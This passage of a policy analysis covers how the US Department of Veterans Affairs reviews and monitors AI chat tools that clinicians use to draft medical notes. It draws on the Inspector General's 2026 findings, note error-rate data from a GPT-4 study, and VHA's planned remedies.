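Part of the regional layer survives in the networks' AI leads, who are to help write VHA's rules on chat tools. Their role is advisory, and neither VHA nor the VA Office of Inspector General described them as reviewing individual tools. It is therefore unclear how much of NAII's original design is in operation.

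VHA's current reorganization could disrupt reviews because NAII assigns reviewers by network. If VHA merges networks or moves their staff, it will have to decide who takes over each region's tools, and NAII may have to train new reviewers. The OIG noted in June 2026 that VA was transforming VHA's management structure, but did not assess the effect on AI.

### Buying AI without formal approval

The OIG found that VHA staff could develop or acquire AI without formal approval from NAII or the CAIO's team. This is mostly compatible with the three-step review, because a tool has to pass the review only before it goes into operation. VHA appoints some of the reviewers and the Council makes the final decision, so a tool could complete the whole process without anyone at NAII approving it.

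The finding exposes a weakness in how VA discovers tools that need review. When owners do not come forward, VA relies on its security and purchasing checks to find AI. Those checks apply to systems, while OMB's rules apply to each use. If clinicians find a new medical use for software that VA has already approved, there may be no new check to alert reviewers, in which case the review depends on someone deciding to fill in the form.

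The OIG's inspection covered chat tools and did not test whether other clinical tools had passed review before launch. An inspector could test this by sampling deployed tools and comparing the date of each signed impact assessment with the date clinicians first used the tool on patients. If many assessments were late or missing, the problem would include VA's failure to follow its own plan as well as NAII's lack of a formal role.

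## Monitoring AI tools once clinicians use them

The best-documented gap in VA's monitoring of AI concerns two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which it provides to all staff. VA lets employees enter patient information into both. A clinician can paste in a transcript of a visit, add an instruction, and copy the resulting text into the patient's medical record.

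The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed this practice between October 14, 2025 and February 5, 2026, pausing for about three weeks during a government shutdown. On January 15, before finishing their interviews, the inspectors published a memorandum warning of a possible risk to patients. They published their final report on June 11.

### What the inspectors examined

The inspectors interviewed VHA and OIT leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They also reviewed prompts that staff had shared with each other and searched VA's patient safety reports for mentions of AI. They did not compare AI-drafted notes with what happened during visits or test either tool for errors, so their evidence is much stronger on how VA managed the tools than on what happened to patients. They identified no patient harmed by the tools, but their methods were unlikely to reveal one.

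The shared prompts came from an app that two VHA employees had built on the CAIO team's online forum. The OIG classified 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and 6 for other purposes.

Fifty-nine percent of the shared prompts were clinical, which is good evidence that staff wanted the tools for clinical work but does not show how often they used them that way. A prompt appears once in the app whether one person tried it or hundreds of clinicians use it every day. Staff chose what to upload, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. Clinicians who never shared their prompts are missing from the sample. The clinical share of all use could therefore be very different, and the inspectors found that VA had no way to measure it.

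The widely repeated figure of more than 15,000 staff using the tools is wrong. The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* reported it, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) pointed out that the OIG never gave this number. It probably comes from adding the active users of the CAIO team's forum to those of NAII's, which makes 15,832. That total counts anyone active in both forums twice, and it may include people who follow the discussion but have never used AI on a patient's record.

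### Whether the chat tools are high-impact

VA classified Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact and applied OMB's safeguards to it, but did neither for the chat tools. VA's AI leaders told the OIG that the chat tools were comparable to search engines and emphasized each user's responsibility. One leader said the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool turns the material it receives into new text. If a clinician gives VA GPT a visit transcript and asks for a note, it produces the same kind of document as the scribe. VA GPT is harder to control in one respect, because clinicians write their own instructions for it, whereas VA can test the scribe as one product doing one job.

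VA could argue more persuasively that the tools don't meet OMB's definition of high-impact AI because their output is not a "principal basis" for medical decisions. After the January memorandum, a VA official said that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make care decisions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

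The inspectors reasoned similarly about their own use of AI. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and said this was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. But they used standardized, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the original documents. VA told clinicians to check output too, but had no system for finding out whether they did.

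This argument also conflicts with VA's treatment of the scribe, which VA classed as high-impact even though clinicians check its drafts too. Notes from a chat tool carry the same risks.

OMB's rules apply to each use of AI, so a chat tool that was not built for medicine can still have high-impact uses. VA could have classed drafting clinical notes with VA GPT as high-impact without doing the same for drafting emails. Its 2025 inventory had a category for uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", but Nextgov/FCW found that VA had put nothing in it. The inventory therefore contains no indication that VA had considered the clinical use of chat tools as a possible exception and decided that it did not need the safeguards.

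### Why safety reports did not mention AI

VHA policy gives the National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) and the Office of Quality Management operational oversight of patient safety programs. But the VA Office of Inspector General reported in its January memorandum that NAII's leaders and the CAIO's team, who cooperated informally, did not coordinate with NCPS when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The AI lead at NCPS told the inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness". NCPS had met once with VHA's Digital Health Office about AI, and its attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group.

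VHA collects reports of medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. Staff submit about 180,000 reports a year. The OIG searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

That result is weak evidence about whether AI has harmed patients. Suppose a chat tool leaves a drug allergy out of a note, the clinician misses the omission, and a colleague later prescribes the drug. The colleague sees no label showing that AI drafted the note. If the patient has a reaction, staff will probably report a medication error. The patient safety manager then chooses a cause from a list that does not include AI. The inspectors' search would miss this case and others like it.

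The AI lead at NCPS described the same problem. A manager may classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's part in it. "It's very tricky," the AI lead said. "We don't have the best answer yet." VA also could not use medical records to trace incidents back to AI, because it had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write.

The absence of AI from the reports is a reason to doubt them. VA uses so many AI tools that it is much more likely that staff did not record AI's role than that every tool worked without a noticeable error. Some reports may also have named a product without calling it AI. The OIG did not publish its search terms or the period it searched.

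NCPS had tried to fix part of this before the inspectors raised it. In 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the system's list of causes, but the request did not lead to a formal decision. After the January memorandum, NCPS planned to work with the agency on adding an AI category in an upcoming update. It also planned to teach staff to recognize and report AI-related events, and to look for AI as a contributing factor in root cause analyses, the investigations that follow serious incidents.

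A new category for AI-related reports will help only when someone knows that AI was involved. Even then, a rise in these reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tools are causing more harm, that more clinicians are using them, or that staff have become better at reporting. To tell these apart, VA needs to know how many notes AI helped to write. Labeling those notes in the medical record would give VA that count and let investigators find the notes after an incident.

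### How often AI-written notes contain errors

Since VA had no error rates of its own, the OIG cited a published study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The study used the language model GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock medical consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

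The OIG reported a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, with 44 percent of the hallucinations major, and an omission rate of 3.5 percent, with 17 percent of the omissions major. The rates have different denominators, so they cannot be added, but both can be converted into errors per 100 notes because the study covered 450 notes.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
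| Errors found | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per 100 notes | About 42 | About 380 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | About 19 | About 64 |

The percentages look small because they are per sentence. The average note had 29 sentences and came from a transcript of 110 sentences, so the same results amount to more than 80 major errors per 100 notes. Some notes probably had several major errors, so the number of notes with at least one was probably lower.

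These numbers are not an estimate for VA. Asgari and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, not VA GPT or Copilot Chat, and a newer model might do better. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was using the study to improve its own product. The totals also combine 18 experiments of 25 notes each, including some that tested methods the researchers then rejected and one in which clinicians wrote the notes.

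The differences between the experiments are more useful to VA than the average. One prompt with detailed style rules produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. When the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Each experiment had only 25 notes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large.

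This supports the OIG's criticism that VA neither selected nor tested the prompts its staff were sharing. Extracting the facts first made the notes worse, but it sounds like a sensible precaution, and a clinician could easily recommend it to colleagues in good faith. Without tests, nobody at VA would know about the problem.

Clinicians' notes in the study had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's, so the study does not show that AI writes worse notes than doctors do. Asgari and colleagues also cite earlier research by Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Those averages are close to the study's overall results, although the two teams may have counted errors differently.

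VA could measure its own error rate in much the same way, by having clinicians compare a sample of AI-drafted notes with recordings or transcripts of the visits. The OIG pointed to 2025 federal guidance that calls for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data". The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's medical facilities, also recommends ongoing quality checks and a voluntary, blinded way for staff to report AI-related safety events.

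### Fast access and proportionate safeguards

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had prioritized rapid access to the chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. The OIG criticized the leaders who supplied the tools, although FedScoop's headline, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, attributes the haste to clinicians.

Those leaders could cite White House instructions. In memorandum M-25-21, OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". MeriTalk reported that a fact sheet issued four days later described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The OIG acknowledged that one AI leader's preference for delegating risk management to the lowest reasonable level was consistent with the memorandum.

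VA's approach is also defensible on practical grounds. Nobody can test a general-purpose chat tool on every question staff might ask, and a long review would delay help for clinicians with a lot of paperwork. But VA did not need to test every use. Note-writing was the most common purpose among the clinical prompts, and VA was already testing the scribe for that job.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to manage risk in ways "proportionate to the anticipated risks" of each use. An agency can do this while cutting bureaucracy if it drops checks that achieve little and keeps those that protect patients. VA's leaders followed the instruction to cut bureaucracy more closely than the one to manage risk. They left much of the risk management to individual clinicians, who see only their own notes. A clinician can correct a mistake in a draft but cannot tell that the same mistake is appearing in other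 hospitals. Someone has to look for such patterns across VHA, and in 2025 nobody had the data to do it.

### VHA's plan for April 2027

The OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health. VHA set April 2027 as the target for completing all of them.

| Recommendation | VHA's response | What VHA promised |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use; define permitted clinical uses, oversight and ways to reduce risk | Concurred in principle | Guidance on clinical use, controls to enforce it, and penalties for inappropriate use |
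| Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards used for tools such as the scribe | Concurred | Quality checks before and during clinical use, and an up-to-date list of the tools |
| Add AI risks to patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Concurred | Changes to the reporting system and educational material |

NAII and the CAIO's office must write the guidance for the first two recommendations in their joint Workgroup. NCPS leads the changes to the reporting system. VHA did not explain why it agreed to the first recommendation only in principle.

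The promised checks cover much of what OMB requires for high-impact AI, including tests before use, impact assessments, continued monitoring and training. In its reply to the OIG, however, VHA did not mention appeals for patients or commit to classifying the chat tools as high-impact. OMB's April 2026 deadline has passed, so if VA classified the tools as high-impact now, it would presumably have to suspend their clinical use until they met the requirements, or obtain a waiver. That gives VA a reason to adopt similar safeguards without the high-impact label.

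Some of the work was under way by May 2026. NCPS had supplied safety information, and the CAIO's office had added it to support materials for upcoming AI products. Neither tool had web search during the OIG's review, but VHA later reported that Copilot Chat did. Web search could make its answers more current, but VA would need to repeat any tests it had done on the earlier version.

John Bartrum, the Under Secretary who accepted the recommendations in May, left on July 6, less than a month after the OIG published its report. He said he would focus on his family and health, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*, which does not link his departure to the OIG's findings. John Figueroa replaced him as acting head of VHA. In an email to staff quoted in FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*, Figueroa listed the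 AI scribe among the technologies VHA would continue to adopt.

VHA assigned the guidance to a committee, so the work can continue without Bartrum. But the committee also depends on AI leads in the regional networks, and VHA is reorganizing. In December 2026, Secretary Doug Collins said the framework for the new structure was in place and VA was carrying it out, according to *VA healthcare reorganization complete, being ‘fine-tuned,’ Secretary Collins says* (Kime, 2026).

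In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open, but the target date was still far off. By early December, VHA had apparently not published the guidance or announced a decision on whether the chat tools are high-impact.
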